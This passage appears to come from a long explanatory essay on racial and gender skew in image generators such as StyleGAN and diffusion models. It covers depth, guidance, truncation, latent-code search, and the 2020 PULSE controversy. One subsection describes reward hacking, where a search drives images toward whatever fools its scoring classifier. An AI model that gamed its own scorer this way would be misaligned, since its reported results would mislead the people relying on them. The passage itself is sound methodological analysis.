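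Counts of outputs are better evidence than the discriminator's scores, and they suggest that its preferences have only a small effect on racial shares. StyleGAN3's discriminator has the same design as that of StyleGAN2, whose outputs had racial shares close to FFHQ's. The scores are also a poor guide to the gender of outputs. Images of short-haired white men scored highest, but earlier research found that StyleGAN most often generated white women. The discriminator's preferences could still affect lighting or skin tone within each group, which counts of broad categories would miss.

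### Depth of the network

A diffusion network compresses the noisy image through a series of encoding blocks before estimating the noise. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks with more blocks favour the majority. In its analogy, sampling is a ball rolling downhill into a valley, and each valley represents one or more memorised training images. The more abstract representations in deeper networks smooth the landscape, so neighbouring valleys merge. A merged valley tends to produce an image of whichever group had more of the original valleys.

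In tests on handwritten sixes and nines in proportions from 60:40 to 90:10, networks with two blocks stayed close to the training shares, while deeper ones produced fewer of the rarer digit. Networks trained on CelebA, in which 58.3% of the photographs show women, generated 10,000 faces.

| Encoding blocks | Share of women in the outputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 59.7% |
| 2 (larger network) | 59.2% |
| 3 | 60.8% |
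| 4 | 62.8% |
| 5 | 69.6% |
| 6 | 71.2% |

In the experiment with digits, a larger two-block network had about as many parameters as the six-block one, but its outputs still stayed close to the training shares. The number of parameters is therefore unlikely to explain the results. The differences are also far too large to be sampling error, which is about one point either way for 10,000 faces.

The proposed mechanism is less secure, because it depends on how mixed neighbouring valleys are, and Hakemi and colleagues' argument does not show this. Suppose each merged valley combines three original ones, chosen at random, and produces an image of whichever group had at least two of the three. A group with 10% of the valleys would then get only 2.8% of the outputs. If nine valleys merged each time, the share of men would fall from 41.7% in CelebA to 30.3% in the outputs, which is close to the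 five-block result. But neighbouring valleys are not chosen at random. Faces of men probably lie closer to other faces of men, and if every merged valley contained only one gender, merging would not change the shares. Depth also changes other things about a network besides how abstract its representations are, including how hard it is to train.

Hakemi and colleagues' result for CelebA is difficult to reconcile with that of Zhang and colleagues, who trained a large diffusion model on the same photographs. Gender was one of the clear-cut attributes, whose shifts averaged 0.71 points. A 13-point shift in gender would have accounted for that whole average, so more than a dozen other attributes could not have shifted at all. Zhang and colleagues also found smaller shifts in their larger model, but they made it larger by widening its layers, so they did not test depth directly. Hakemi and colleagues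 report one figure for each depth, so it is unclear how much that figure would vary if they repeated the training. The evidence supports an effect of depth in the networks they trained, but it does not establish that deep diffusion models in general favour the majority.

### Truncation, guidance and the sampler

A group can also lose room after training has finished. Karras and colleagues motivate truncation by pointing out that generators learn the sparse parts of the training data poorly. Their version replaces each vector w by

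w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where w̄ is the average vector and ψ is less than 1. As ψ falls to zero, every output approaches the same average face. People do tend to prefer the results: in Maluleke and colleagues' comparisons, raters chose images with ψ = 0.5 over untruncated ones 58.7% of the time. But this is also the setting that removed Black faces from the FFHQ model's samples.

Text-to-image models have a similar control, called guidance. At each step, the network estimates the direction towards more probable images twice, once with the prompt y and once with an empty prompt ∅. Classifier-free guidance, the usual form, exaggerates the difference between the two estimates:

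guided estimate = s(x|y) + w·(s(x|y) − s(x|∅)).

Here w is the guidance scale, not StyleGAN's vector w. Truncation changes which codes we use, whereas guidance changes the image that a given starting noise produces. Guidance can therefore change each group's latent volume even though the network's weights and the prior stay the same.

The direction of the change depends on how the prompt compares with the empty prompt. Suppose that a prompt affects only the balance of men and women, and that the sampler follows the guided density exactly. The odds of a man are then

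(odds with the prompt)^(1+w) / (odds with the empty prompt)^w.

If, without guidance, 80% of the images for "engineer" and half of those for the empty prompt show men, a guidance scale of 1 raises the share of men for "engineer" to 94%, and a scale of 3 raises it to 99.6%. If 80% of the images for the empty prompt also show men, guidance doesn't change the share for "engineer". If 90% do, a scale of 1 lowers it to 64%.

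Real models show the same broad pattern as this idealised calculation. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports less amplification when the prompt and the empty prompt had similar group balances. In FLUX.2, a text-to-image model, the skew grew as the guidance scale increased. In a version of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had fine-tuned to produce balanced groups, the balance drifted when the scale changed.

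Kim and colleagues separate the two sources of skew by choosing a reference scale, such as the one at which guidance is off. Model bias is the difference between a group's share at that scale and its target share. Guidance bias is the further change when the user selects another scale. They also prove that classifier guidance would leave the group ratios of its target distribution unchanged if the classifier's scores had the same distribution in every group. In this older method, a separate classifier steers the image towards the requested category. For classifier-free guidance, they use an approximate remedy that shifts the representation of the empty prompt to suit each request. This made group shares steadier across scales without retraining the diffusion model or reducing image quality.

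Other sampling settings matter too. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) took diffusion models trained on data in which two attributes were strongly correlated and varied only the sampler's guidance scale, number of steps and amount of fresh noise. Depending on these settings, the same network could produce outputs in which the correlation was stronger or weaker than in its training data. The researchers had expected departures from a deterministic path, such as those caused by fresh noise, to produce more of the rare combinations of attributes.

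These results complicate comparisons between models, since two studies of the same network can report different shares if they use different samplers. A thorough test would have to cover every guidance scale that people use. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that this normally requires a full run for every combination of prompt, scale and random seed, and proposes instead a model that estimates the shares and needs less computation.

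## What gradient search on latent codes can and cannot prove

Counting samples is a slow way to find out whether a model can produce a very rare group. A gradient search might find a suitable latent code in a few hundred steps, which makes it an attractive test of capability, but both success and failure can have several explanations.

### The algorithm

The search needs a score r(x), which measures how well an output x meets the goal. The score might be the logarithm of a classifier's probability that a face belongs to group B, or the closeness of the output to a given photograph. The search then runs as follows:

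1. Draw a code z from the prior.
2. Compute the output G(z) and its score.
3. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to z, leaving the generator's weights frozen.
4. Move z a small step in the direction that raises the score.
5. Return z to the typical region, or penalise it for leaving.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the score is high enough or the budget runs out, then start again from a new random code.

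The gradient in step 3 comes from the chain rule,

∇_z r(G(z)) = J(z)ᵀ ∇_x r(x),

where J(z) is the matrix of derivatives of every output number with respect to every latent number. The factor ∇_x r(x) is the change in the pixels that would raise the score fastest. Multiplying by J(z)ᵀ converts it into a change in the code. Training uses the same backward calculation to adjust the weights, but here only z changes.

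*It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this method to get more varied pictures from text-to-image models. It freezes the model, the prompt and the scoring networks, and adjusts several starting noises together so that the pictures differ. For one model, if a picture's quality score falls below a threshold, it also resets that picture to its last acceptable code. A search can be quick, as in *Image2StyleGAN* (Abdal, Qin and Wonka, 2019), which ran 5,000 steps per image in under seven minutes on one graphics card.

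### Keeping codes at a typical length

Without step 5, nothing stops the search from leaving the region where ordinary codes lie. The simplest remedy is projection, which rescales the code after every step:

z ← √d · z / ‖z‖.

Rescaling every code to length √d puts it on a sphere, which has radius 22.6 for d = 512. Menon and colleagues did this in PULSE. Rescaling changes the length of a random code by only a few per cent, and Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) show in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* that two text-to-image models still gave realistic images from rescaled codes.

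The other remedy is to add a penalty, −K, based on the probability of each length under the prior:

K = (d − 1) log‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2.

K is the logarithm of the probability density of the length, apart from a constant, so it peaks at the most common length, √(d − 1). It pushes a code at half that length strongly outwards and a code at twice that length inwards. Near the peak, changing the length by δ lowers K by only about δ², so the penalty barely affects codes whose lengths are already typical.

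An ordinary squared-norm penalty, ‖z‖²/2, is also the negative log density of a Gaussian prior, apart from a constant, but it pulls codes towards the untypical centre of the latent space. Its gradient is z, so each step of size η multiplies any part of the code that doesn't affect the score by 1 − η. With η = 0.01, those parts shrink to 37% of their original size in 100 steps, and they continue towards zero. If the score depends on only 12 of 512 latent numbers, the other 500 shrink in this way, which leaves the code near the centre. K avoids this through the term (d − 1) log‖z‖, which pushes short codes outwards.

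### The argument from a successful search

Suppose ordinary samples contain almost no members of B, but a search finds one. The case against inability as an explanation has four premises:

- The search found an output that really belongs to B.
- Its code is typical of the codes that ordinary sampling draws.
- The generator's weights stayed frozen.
- The output is as good as the model's outputs for other groups.

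If all four hold, the model can produce at least some good images of B, so complete inability does not explain why B is rare. Partial inability might still explain it. A generator could draw young women in B well and fail with everyone else in the group, and a search that kept returning young women would not reveal those failures. We would need many varied successes to rule this out.

The premise that the weights stayed frozen is easy to check, but it establishes less than it seems to because the search may change other things that ordinary sampling leaves alone, such as separate vectors for each layer of the network. The other premises are harder to check.

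### Codes of typical length that are not typical

Bodin and colleagues tested whether the right length is enough for a latent code to produce a plausible image. They scaled a vector of equal entries to the most likely length and gave it to the same two text-to-image models, and both failed. The vector's density under the prior was no lower than that of ordinary codes, so checking density would not have caught the problem either.

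Bodin and colleagues recommend a broader test of whether a code's entries look like draws from a bell curve. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between the share of entries below any given value and the share the bell curve predicts. They ran a sampler backwards to obtain codes for 200 photographs. Many of the codes reproduced their photographs accurately but failed this test badly, so an accurate output is not enough to show that a code is typical. When the researchers blended pairs of codes, they avoided many poor images by using only codes that passed.

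A code can pass the test and still be one that random sampling would almost never produce. The test ignores the order of the entries, so sorting a random code from smallest to largest would not change the result, even though a diffusion model would then receive a smooth ramp instead of noise. A code can also be extreme in one particular direction. Suppose a 512-number code produces B only if it lies more than 6 standard deviations out along a direction that involves all the numbers equally, with mixed signs. About one random code in a billion does. A search could reach that region by shifting each entry up or down by 0.27, which would raise the code's length to about 23.4. Both the length and the spread of the entries would still look ordinary.

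Willis, Duckworth and colleagues (2025) restrict the search more tightly in *Sample-Efficient Optimisation over the Outputs of Generative Models*. They draw several codes from the prior, called seeds, and search only among combinations of them with non-negative weights whose squares sum to 1. If the weights are chosen in advance, the combination is itself a draw from the prior. But a search chooses the weights after seeing the results, so this guarantee weakens as the number of seeds grows. Along any fixed direction, the best combination of K random seeds typically reaches about √(K/2) standard deviations. With 3 seeds that is 1.2, which is unremarkable, but with 90 seeds, the largest number in their image experiments, it is 6.7.

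A search can therefore show that B has some latent volume without showing whether that volume is 1% or one in a billion. One way to learn more is to mix the successful code with fresh noise,

z′ = z·cos θ + ε·sin θ,

which keeps the length about right, and to see how large θ can be before B disappears. If B survives substantial mixing, its region is fairly broad around that code.

### Images that satisfy only the scorer

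A search guided by a classifier looks for images that the classifier labels as B, including images that it labels wrongly. These errors also distort counts of random samples, but they are a bigger problem for a gradient search. It moves towards whatever raises the classifier's score, so it may reach errors that random sampling would hardly ever find.

Researchers call this reward hacking. *MIRA* (2025) describes noise searches in text-to-image models that produce oversaturated, high-contrast or otherwise unnatural images with high scores. Keeping the noise close to its starting point is not enough to prevent this, because tiny changes in the noise can produce very different images. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) shows an example in which all the samples had left the model's original distribution after 1,000 gradient steps. It attributes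 much of the problem to noise vectors from low-probability regions, on which the network had little training, and uses the concentration of high-dimensional Gaussians to detect them.

We should therefore judge success with something the search did not use. Harrington and colleagues report several measures of variety besides the one they optimised, and they asked people to judge the results. A second classifier is useful, but it may make the same mistakes as the first if both were trained on similar photographs. For claims about how people look, human labels are safer, provided the labellers do not know which group the search targeted.

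### Search spaces wider than the model's own

In StyleGAN, the search can adjust z, the intermediate vector w, or each of the 18 copies of w separately. Each of these spaces can produce every image the previous one can, but a successful search proves less as the space grows.

| What the search adjusts | Numbers | Could ordinary sampling give the result? |
|---|---|---|
| z, on its sphere | 512 | Yes, though perhaps extremely rarely |
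| One w for all layers | 512 | Only if some z maps to that w |
| 18 separate w vectors | 9,216 | Only if a single w from the mapping network gives the same image |

Abdal and colleagues showed that the largest space can represent images quite unlike the training data. They took a StyleGAN trained on the faces in FFHQ and tried to reproduce 25 pictures of human faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings. Searching for a single w did not give reasonable results. When they adjusted all 18 vectors separately, they got good human faces and fairly good versions of everything else.

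| Picture | Average distance from the mean w |
|---|---|
| Human face | 31 |
| Cat | 71 |
| Dog | 75 |
| Car | 83 |
| Painting | 104 |

These results do not mean that the face model had learned to generate cats. Abdal and colleagues got good faces when they blended the codes of two human faces, but blends of other pictures failed, and blends between different kinds of picture showed faint outlines of human faces. The researchers suspect that the early layers still produce something like a face and that the later layers cover it. They conclude that "only the embedding of faces is semantically meaningful".

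The search also reproduced damaged photographs faithfully, including a missing nose that a model restricted to complete faces would have had to fill in. StyleGANs trained on cars and on cats gave worse reproductions than the face model, even though the test pictures included cars and cats. Accuracy in this space is therefore a poor guide to what a model has learned. Reproducing a particular cat with this search would be weak evidence that a cat model had learned to draw it, because the face model can reproduce it too.

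*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), which introduced StyleGAN2, makes the same objection to separate vectors, that they let a search reproduce "arbitrary images that should have no latent representation". It searches for a single w instead. That search also adjusts the random noise that each layer receives, so it includes a penalty to keep the noise from carrying part of the picture.

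We can check whether a w resembles those the mapping network usually produces. In *Improved StyleGAN Embedding*, Zhu, Abdal and colleagues (2020) undid the last nonlinear step of the mapping network, then shifted and rescaled the result so that it had mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. The transformed vectors v are close to Gaussian, so an ordinary v has a squared length of about 512. They tested this approximation by drawing vectors from a Gaussian in the new space and converting them back to images. The images scored 3.28 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, compared with 2.81 for ordinary samples and 76.63 for samples from a Gaussian fitted directly to w.

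When Zhu and colleagues searched over 18 vectors without constraints, the squared length of v grew far beyond normal while the reproduction hardly improved. Adding a penalty on ‖v‖² kept it low with almost no loss of accuracy. But like other squared-norm penalties, this one pulls v towards the centre, which here is close to the average face. The results may look good but still be less varied than ordinary samples.

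Another check is whether the image is stable under small changes to its latent code. Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, report that pictures from outside the training domain can have unstable codes, so that a small perturbation badly distorts the image. If small changes badly distort a supposed member of B but not majority faces, the search may have constructed the image instead of finding something the model had learned.

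### Every output from some input

For some models, we can know that B has a code without running a search. Jiang and Haghtalab prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) that many common architectures are almost always surjective, meaning that every possible output has an input that produces it.

Their proof for one common building block is short. The block computes

g(x) = x + f(N(x)),

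where N is a normalisation that keeps its output within a fixed size and f is any continuous function. Since N(x) is bounded, f(N(x)) never exceeds some length M. To produce a target y, we need an x that satisfies

x = y − f(N(x)).

The right-hand side maps the ball of radius M + ‖y‖ + 1 into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point unmoved, and that point is the input we need.

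The proof only requires f to be continuous, so it works for random weights as well as trained ones. It guarantees only that x lies within distance M of y. If M is small compared with y, the input x is nearly a copy of the target y.

Jiang and Haghtalab extend the result to diffusion models without fresh noise, in which the code and the output have the same size. Almost every such network is surjective, meaning that it has a code for every possible output, so the existence of a code for B is not evidence about training. They distinguish surjectivity from capability, since a function that returns its input unchanged is also surjective. They also warn that the necessary inputs may be very large or atypical, and may be hard to find. The theorem doesn't cover StyleGAN, whose 512 latent numbers are far too few to produce every possible image of 3 million numbers.

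A language model normally takes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a vector. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) kept the weights of Llama-3.1-8B fixed and used gradients to adjust one input vector until the model predicted a chosen text. With a single vector, the model could correctly predict at least 99% of the tokens in passages of up to 1,568 tokens when it received the true preceding text at each step.

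The results were much the same for old books, which the model had probably seen in training, and for fan fiction published after October 2024. One vector could even store 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. For the book passages, the vector supplied about 4,900 bits of information on average, which means much of the specific content came from the input. *Memory Tokens* (2025) uses a similar method, in which each new text needs its own trained vector. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) gets several correct tokens from a frozen model in a single pass.

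Training still matters in these experiments, because better-trained models could generally use more of the vector's capacity. But reproducing a particular list of random words doesn't show that Llama had learned it. Similarly, reproducing a specific photograph by adjusting thousands of numbers doesn't show that a generator had learned that photograph. When the search has a broad goal, the result depends more on the generator. If 4% of codes produce B, selecting one of them takes only log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits, and the network's weights and the random remainder of the code determine everything else about the face.

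### Why searches fail

A failed search may mean that the typical region contains no good images of B, or just that the search got stuck at a local optimum, where every small step makes the score worse although a much better code exists elsewhere. Restarting from other random codes helps only if some of them lead to a good optimum, and if few do, the search may need a great many restarts.

Starting the search from more codes does not help if the gradient is too weak to move them. Suppose a classifier computes a number s and reports the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If the search maximises p, the gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), which is only 0.000045 at s = −10. If it maximises log p instead, the factor is 1 − p, which is almost 1. Maximising p therefore barely moves the code, while maximising log p makes steady progress with the same network and the same goal. The difference matters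 most for images that look least like B.

The number of steps and the starting point can also affect some kinds of image more than others. In Abdal and colleagues' experiments, the score for a human face settled after about 1,000 steps, while cats, dogs and cars took about 3,000 and a painting about 5,000. A limit of 1,000 steps would therefore have exaggerated the differences between these image types. Compared with a random start, starting from the average w lowered the final error by 12% for human faces but raised it by 10% for cars. If a group's faces lie far from the average, a search that always starts there may make the model look less capable than it is.

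The search can fail even on an image that certainly has a code. Searching for a single w recovered StyleGAN2's own images almost perfectly, but often failed on the original StyleGAN's own images. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* suggests that the original network's mapping from w to images is too complicated for the search. If a search often fails to find faces that the model itself generated, its failure to reproduce a photograph of someone in B is very weak evidence that the model cannot generate that face.

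### Controls for a convincing test

The natural control for a failed search is therefore to test whether the same search can recover the model's own samples. These should include members of B if ordinary sampling has produced any. If it has not, we can use another rare kind of image. For example, if one sample in 1,000 has pink hair, we can start the search only from codes that give other hair colours and see how often it ends at pink hair. If it succeeds from most starts but never finds B, and the scorer recognises both equally well, it becomes more plausible that the model cannot generate B. This is still not certain, since B could be rarer than pink hair or harder to reach from ordinary codes.

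A successful search needs to be compared with a search on a model that should fail. An untrained network is the easiest such model to obtain. Abdal and colleagues tried a network with random weights and got poor reproductions, so the trained weights contributed something to the reproductions of cats and cars. But this may have been only a general ability to draw edges, colours and textures. A network trained on an unrelated subject is a stricter control because it has that ability too.

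The strictest control is a second generator with the same design, trained on the same data with B removed. Suppose the search succeeds from 90% of starts with the original generator and 80% with the B-free one. A success is then only 1.1 times as likely if the model has seen B, so it is hardly evidence that the model learned the group. If the B-free generator succeeds from only 3% of starts, a success is 30 times as likely if the model has seen B. This control is slow, since training StyleGAN2 on FFHQ took nine days, but testing small generators would show whether a given search tends to construct groups that are missing from the training data.

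For both kinds of result, researchers should fix the number of starts in advance and report all of them, along with the step limit, the search space and the typicality tests that each successful code passed.

Testing the quality premise requires raters who do not know where each image came from. They should see images of B and of the majority in random order, with some of each group from the search and some from ordinary sampling. The majority images from the search are needed because the search itself may lower quality. Menon and colleagues had 40 people rate images from PULSE and competing methods, but did not compare ratings between racial groups.

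Groups can differ in quality even when a test finds no significant difference between them. With 100 images per group, about 80% of them acceptable, the margin of error on the difference is 11 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a gap of 10 points. With 1,000 images per group, the margin is 3.5 points. The test should also include real photographs of both groups, because Maluleke and colleagues' raters preferred white faces even when every photograph was real.

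## The PULSE dispute over faces turned white

Many of these difficulties came up in a public dispute in June 2020 over PULSE, Menon and colleagues' program, which uses latent search to turn a tiny picture of a face into a large, sharp one. On 19 June, the programmer Denis Malimonov announced a free online version called Face Depixelizer. The next day, a Twitter user gave it a blurred but recognisable picture of Barack Obama, and it returned a white man. Robert Ness, who teaches machine learning, ran the code on his own computer and got white-looking faces from photographs of himself and of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* mentions further results in which Samuel L. Jackson had blond hair and Muhammad Ali became a white man.

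Researchers accepted that the results were real but disagreed about the cause. StyleGAN might have been unable to generate suitable faces, very few of its latent codes might have produced them, or PULSE's search might have missed them.

### How PULSE looks for a face

At its most extreme setting, PULSE enlarges a picture of 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024. Each pixel of the thumbnail stands for a square of 4,096 pixels in the result, so a vast number of different faces shrink to the same thumbnail. Earlier programs learned from pairs of small and large photographs to keep the average error low, which made them blend the possible faces into a blur. PULSE instead looks for one realistic face G(v) that satisfies

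‖DS(G(v)) − I‖² ≤ 0.001,

where I is the thumbnail, DS is the operation that shrinks an image, and v stands for the latent vectors that the search adjusts. If the left-hand side is an average over the thumbnail, with brightness running from 0 to 1, the typical error is at most about 0.03, or 8 of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital image. The thumbnail therefore fixes the colour of each patch quite closely, but not the reason for that colour. A brown patch on a cheek can come from brown skin or from dim light on pale skin.

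In the paper's experiments, each search started at a random point and took 100 gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.4. After each step, the program moved the vectors back onto a sphere. Each image took about five seconds.

Menon and colleagues tried adjusting StyleGAN's latent code z in the search but dropped this after poor results, which they blamed on z being "not expressive enough" to match the thumbnails. An exact match may often not exist, because a colour thumbnail of this size contains 768 numbers and a code on StyleGAN's sphere has only 511 that can vary freely. But neighbouring pixels in a face are similar, so the true number of constraints is much lower than 768, and the results may instead have been poor because searching through the mapping network was too difficult.

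PULSE adjusts 18 vectors instead, one for each layer of the synthesis network, and adds a penalty on the angles θ between them:

sum over all 153 pairs of θ(vᵢ, vⱼ)².

The penalty is zero when all 18 vectors are equal, as they are in ordinary sampling, but they can differ a little if this improves the match. For the images in the paper, the search also adjusted the random noise in the first five to seven layers, which slightly changes the structure of the face. PULSE may therefore find a face just outside the range that StyleGAN produces by itself.

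The program also approximates the distribution of StyleGAN's intermediate vectors. The code in Damian's *PULSE.py* (2020) passes a million random codes through the mapping network, undoes its last nonlinear step, and records the mean and standard deviation of each of the 512 coordinates. It ignores any correlation between coordinates, which could change a group's share of the space before the search begins. For example, if a group appears when the sum of ten coordinates is above some threshold, and each pair of coordinates has a correlation of 0.1, a group that makes up 4% of ordinary samples would make up only 0.8% once the correlations are removed. If the correlations were negative, removing them would increase the group's share. Nobody appears to have measured which of these happened in PULSE, but the racial shares in StyleGAN's samples may differ from those in the space that PULSE searched.

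### The case for the data

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, gave the simplest explanation: "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said that FFHQ, the dataset StyleGAN had learned from, contained mostly white people, and that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's work on AI ethics, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." LeCun then listed other possible sources of bias, including the model's design, its objective and how people deploy it, but maintained that in this case the bias "clearly comes from the data". Andrey Kurenkov collected the exchange for The Gradient.

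Labels that Maluleke and colleagues later collected confirm LeCun's claim that the faces in FFHQ are mostly white. His prediction about Senegal is also plausible, but it would follow from any of the three explanations. A generator trained only on Senegalese faces might be unable to draw white people, or might give them hardly any latent codes, and a search that favours the majority would favour African faces.

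As a remedy, LeCun proposed showing the network each category equally often during training. The machine learning researcher Alex Rubinsteyn objected that this, too, is a choice about the algorithm. The same unbalanced set of photographs can produce different generators depending on how often training uses each photograph, so the data and the algorithm are not fully separate causes.

In a more specific counterexample, the AI researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that a system trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised squared error, but might make more people look Black if it minimised absolute error. El Mhamdi is right that the loss matters, but the example probably reverses the effects of the two losses. Squared error favours the mean, while absolute error favours the median. Suppose seven of the ten faces that fit a thumbnail have a skin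 brightness of 0.7 and the other three have 0.3. The mean is 0.58 and the median is 0.7, so minimising absolute error gives exactly the majority's value. Neither case describes PULSE, which measures error on the thumbnail and returns a single face without averaging the candidates.

Menon and colleagues' first public statement also pointed to the data. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020) quotes them as saying the bias was "likely inherited from the dataset", though there could be other factors they did not know about. In Vice's *This image of a white Barack Obama is AI's racial bias problem*, they say that PULSE itself was never trained and only searches through what StyleGAN can produce. PULSE therefore cannot have learned a preference for white faces, but an untrained search can still favour one group.

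### The case for mode dropping

Other researchers thought that StyleGAN had failed to learn the variety in its data. In Zentralwerkstatt's *There Is No (Real Life) Use Case for Face Super Resolution*, Fabian Offert observed that FFHQ is more diverse than PULSE's results would suggest. Offert credited Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau and Tom White with suggesting that mode collapse, or mode dropping, was responsible.

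The racial shares in StyleGAN's ordinary samples count against a crude version of this idea. Salminen and colleagues generated 10,000 faces for *Analyzing demographic bias in artificially generated facial pictures* (2020). According to figures quoted by Menon and colleagues, 72.6% showed white people, 13.8% Asian people, 10.1% Black people and 3.4% Indian people. That would be about 1,010 Black and 340 Indian faces. Even if many labels were wrong, StyleGAN had not dropped either group altogether.

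The generator may have dropped or nearly dropped narrower kinds of face. The same study found that the faces leaned towards young people, especially white women, and Obama is neither young nor a woman. If, for example, a third of the faces were male, a fifth were middle-aged or older, and these traits were independent of each other and of race, middle-aged or older Black men would make up 0.7% of samples. The true figure could be lower, because generators may not combine traits independently. Only some of these faces would match a particular thumbnail in pose, lighting and background.

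The difference Offert describes between FFHQ and PULSE's results could also occur with a generator that learned its data well. The results depend on PULSE's search as well as the generator, so they can be less diverse than the training data even if StyleGAN's own samples are not.

### The case for the search

Mario Klingemann, an artist who works with AI, suspected that PULSE's search method was turning the faces white. Using the blurred picture of Obama, he started gradient descent from different random places in the latent space and got more varied faces. The Verge reports that more of them were non-white, and that Klingemann described his method as "the same concept and the same StyleGAN model" with a different way of searching.

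If Klingemann's search stayed among ordinary latent codes, these pictures show that StyleGAN could draw at least some non-white faces that fit the thumbnail. It is unclear whether the search stayed there. A search that let the 18 vectors vary freely could have built such faces from unusual combinations, as Image2StyleGAN did with cats. Klingemann also showed a selection of results without saying how many searches produced them. Offert called the improvement marginal.

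The restarts cannot be the whole difference, because PULSE already starts at a random point. But its code lets the user fix the random seed, so that every run on a given picture starts from the same place. Someone who ran the program once, or repeatedly with the same seed, would have seen only one of its possible answers. The random start also consists of 18 separately drawn vectors, which are almost at right angles to one another in 512 dimensions. The search therefore begins with an odd mixture of 18 faces, and the penalty then pulls the vectors together. Klingemann may have started from something more like an ordinary sample.

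Sachit Menon, one of PULSE's inventors, who is Indian, had a similar experience with the original program. "Sometimes it worked, but a lot of the times it would make me white," he told The Register's *Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases* (2020). If PULSE had ignored the thumbnail and returned random StyleGAN faces, about one in 30 would have looked Indian by Salminen and colleagues' figures. "Sometimes" sounds more frequent than that, which would mean the thumbnail had some influence, though not enough. But Menon didn't say how many times he tried, and one person's photographs cannot establish a rate.

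If the search causes the skew, someone could reduce it without collecting new photographs. TWIML's *Bias in AI* suggests adding constraints to the loss or the search, and cites Klingemann's experiments as a step in that direction.

### Changing the radius of the sphere

Menon and colleagues added a section on bias to their paper, in which they tested three possible causes. The first was that StyleGAN had placed people of colour in low-density regions of its latent space, which PULSE might exclude because it searches only on a sphere. They ran PULSE on spheres of different radii and report that changing the radius "did not seem to have an effect".

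This test could detect a group whose codes lie unusually close to the centre or far from it. But a group can also occupy a small share of the directions at every radius. In the simplest case, its region is a narrow wedge that widens outwards from the centre, so changing the radius does not change its share. All points on a single sphere have the same density under a Gaussian prior, so a group can be rare there without being in a region of low density.

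If the group's region is not a wedge, changing the radius should have had some effect. The centre of PULSE's sphere corresponds roughly to StyleGAN's average face, so shrinking the sphere resembles truncation and could also make Black faces rarer. Suppose Black faces appear beyond a fixed distance in one direction and make up 10.1% of outputs at the normal radius. By the reasoning in the one-number example, their share would fall to 5.5% at 80% of that radius and rise to 14.4% at 120%. With 50 images at each setting, that is about 3, 5 and 7 Black faces, differences too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

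Menon and colleagues do not report the radii, the number of images or the race of the resulting faces. If the radii varied little, or if nearly all the faces were white to begin with, a real effect would have been hard to see.

### Success rates on FairFace

PULSE may also have failed to find a match, in which case the white face would be little evidence of which matching faces StyleGAN can draw. The first public version of the program returned an image even when none of the faces it had tried, once shrunk, matched the thumbnail within the tolerance. Damian added a check for this on 20 June, the day the picture of Obama appeared.

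Menon and colleagues used FairFace, a set of photographs labelled by race, gender and age, to test whether PULSE failed more often for some groups. They took 100 photographs from each group, shrank them by a factor of 64, and ran PULSE five times on each.

| Group in the photograph | Runs that found a match |
|---|---|
| Black | 79.2% |
| White | 83.4% |
| East Asian | 87.0% |
| Middle Eastern | 87.0% |
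| Indian | 87.4% |
| Southeast Asian | 87.4% |
| Latino/Hispanic | 90.2% |
| Male | 88.6% |
| Female | 91.4% |

Photographs of Black people had the lowest success rate, but photographs of white people had the second lowest. If failed searches were the main reason PULSE turned people white, searches should have failed more often for Indian people than for white people, but they failed less often. The evidence supports Menon and colleagues' conclusion that failure to converge was probably not the main cause.

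The table counts any matching face as a success, so PULSE could score 100% for every group even if every face it produced looked white. The table therefore cannot show whether StyleGAN contains enough faces of each group. Indian faces made up only 3.4% of StyleGAN's samples in the earlier study, yet PULSE found a match in 87.4% of runs on photographs of Indian people, and many of those matches may have looked white.

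The differences between the groups are also less certain than they look. If all 500 runs for each group were independent, the margin of error on the 4.2-point difference between Black and white people would be 4.8 points. But runs on the same photograph probably tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would be only 100 independent results per group, and the margin would be about 11 points. The largest difference among the 21 possible comparisons, between Black and Latino people, is also about 11 points.

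The rates for men and women also suggest that the figures are noisy. They average 90.0%, while the rates for the seven racial groups average 85.9%, although all the photographs came from FairFace. Everyone in that dataset belongs to one of the seven groups, so the true average for men and women should fall within the range of the racial rates, probably near the middle, but it almost equals the highest of them. The choice of photographs alone may therefore change a rate by several percentage points, and Menon and colleagues warn that the samples were small.

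PULSE's failure rate seems to have depended more on the type of photograph than on the person's race. PULSE never failed on CelebA-HQ, the high-resolution celebrity photographs used in the researchers' original tests. Almost 90% of those photographs showed white people. On FairFace, it failed in 16.6% of runs on white people, and that increase is larger than the 4.2-point gap between white and Black people. The celebrity photographs also explain why the researchers did not notice the bias earlier, since most of the people in them were white and a white face in the output did not look like an error.

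The 20 June version of the code reports a match if the error fell below the tolerance at any step, but it returns the face from the last step. If the error rose again near the end, the program could report a match and return a face that no longer matched. This probably happened rarely, but it is another reason not to treat the rates as exact.

### Many random starts

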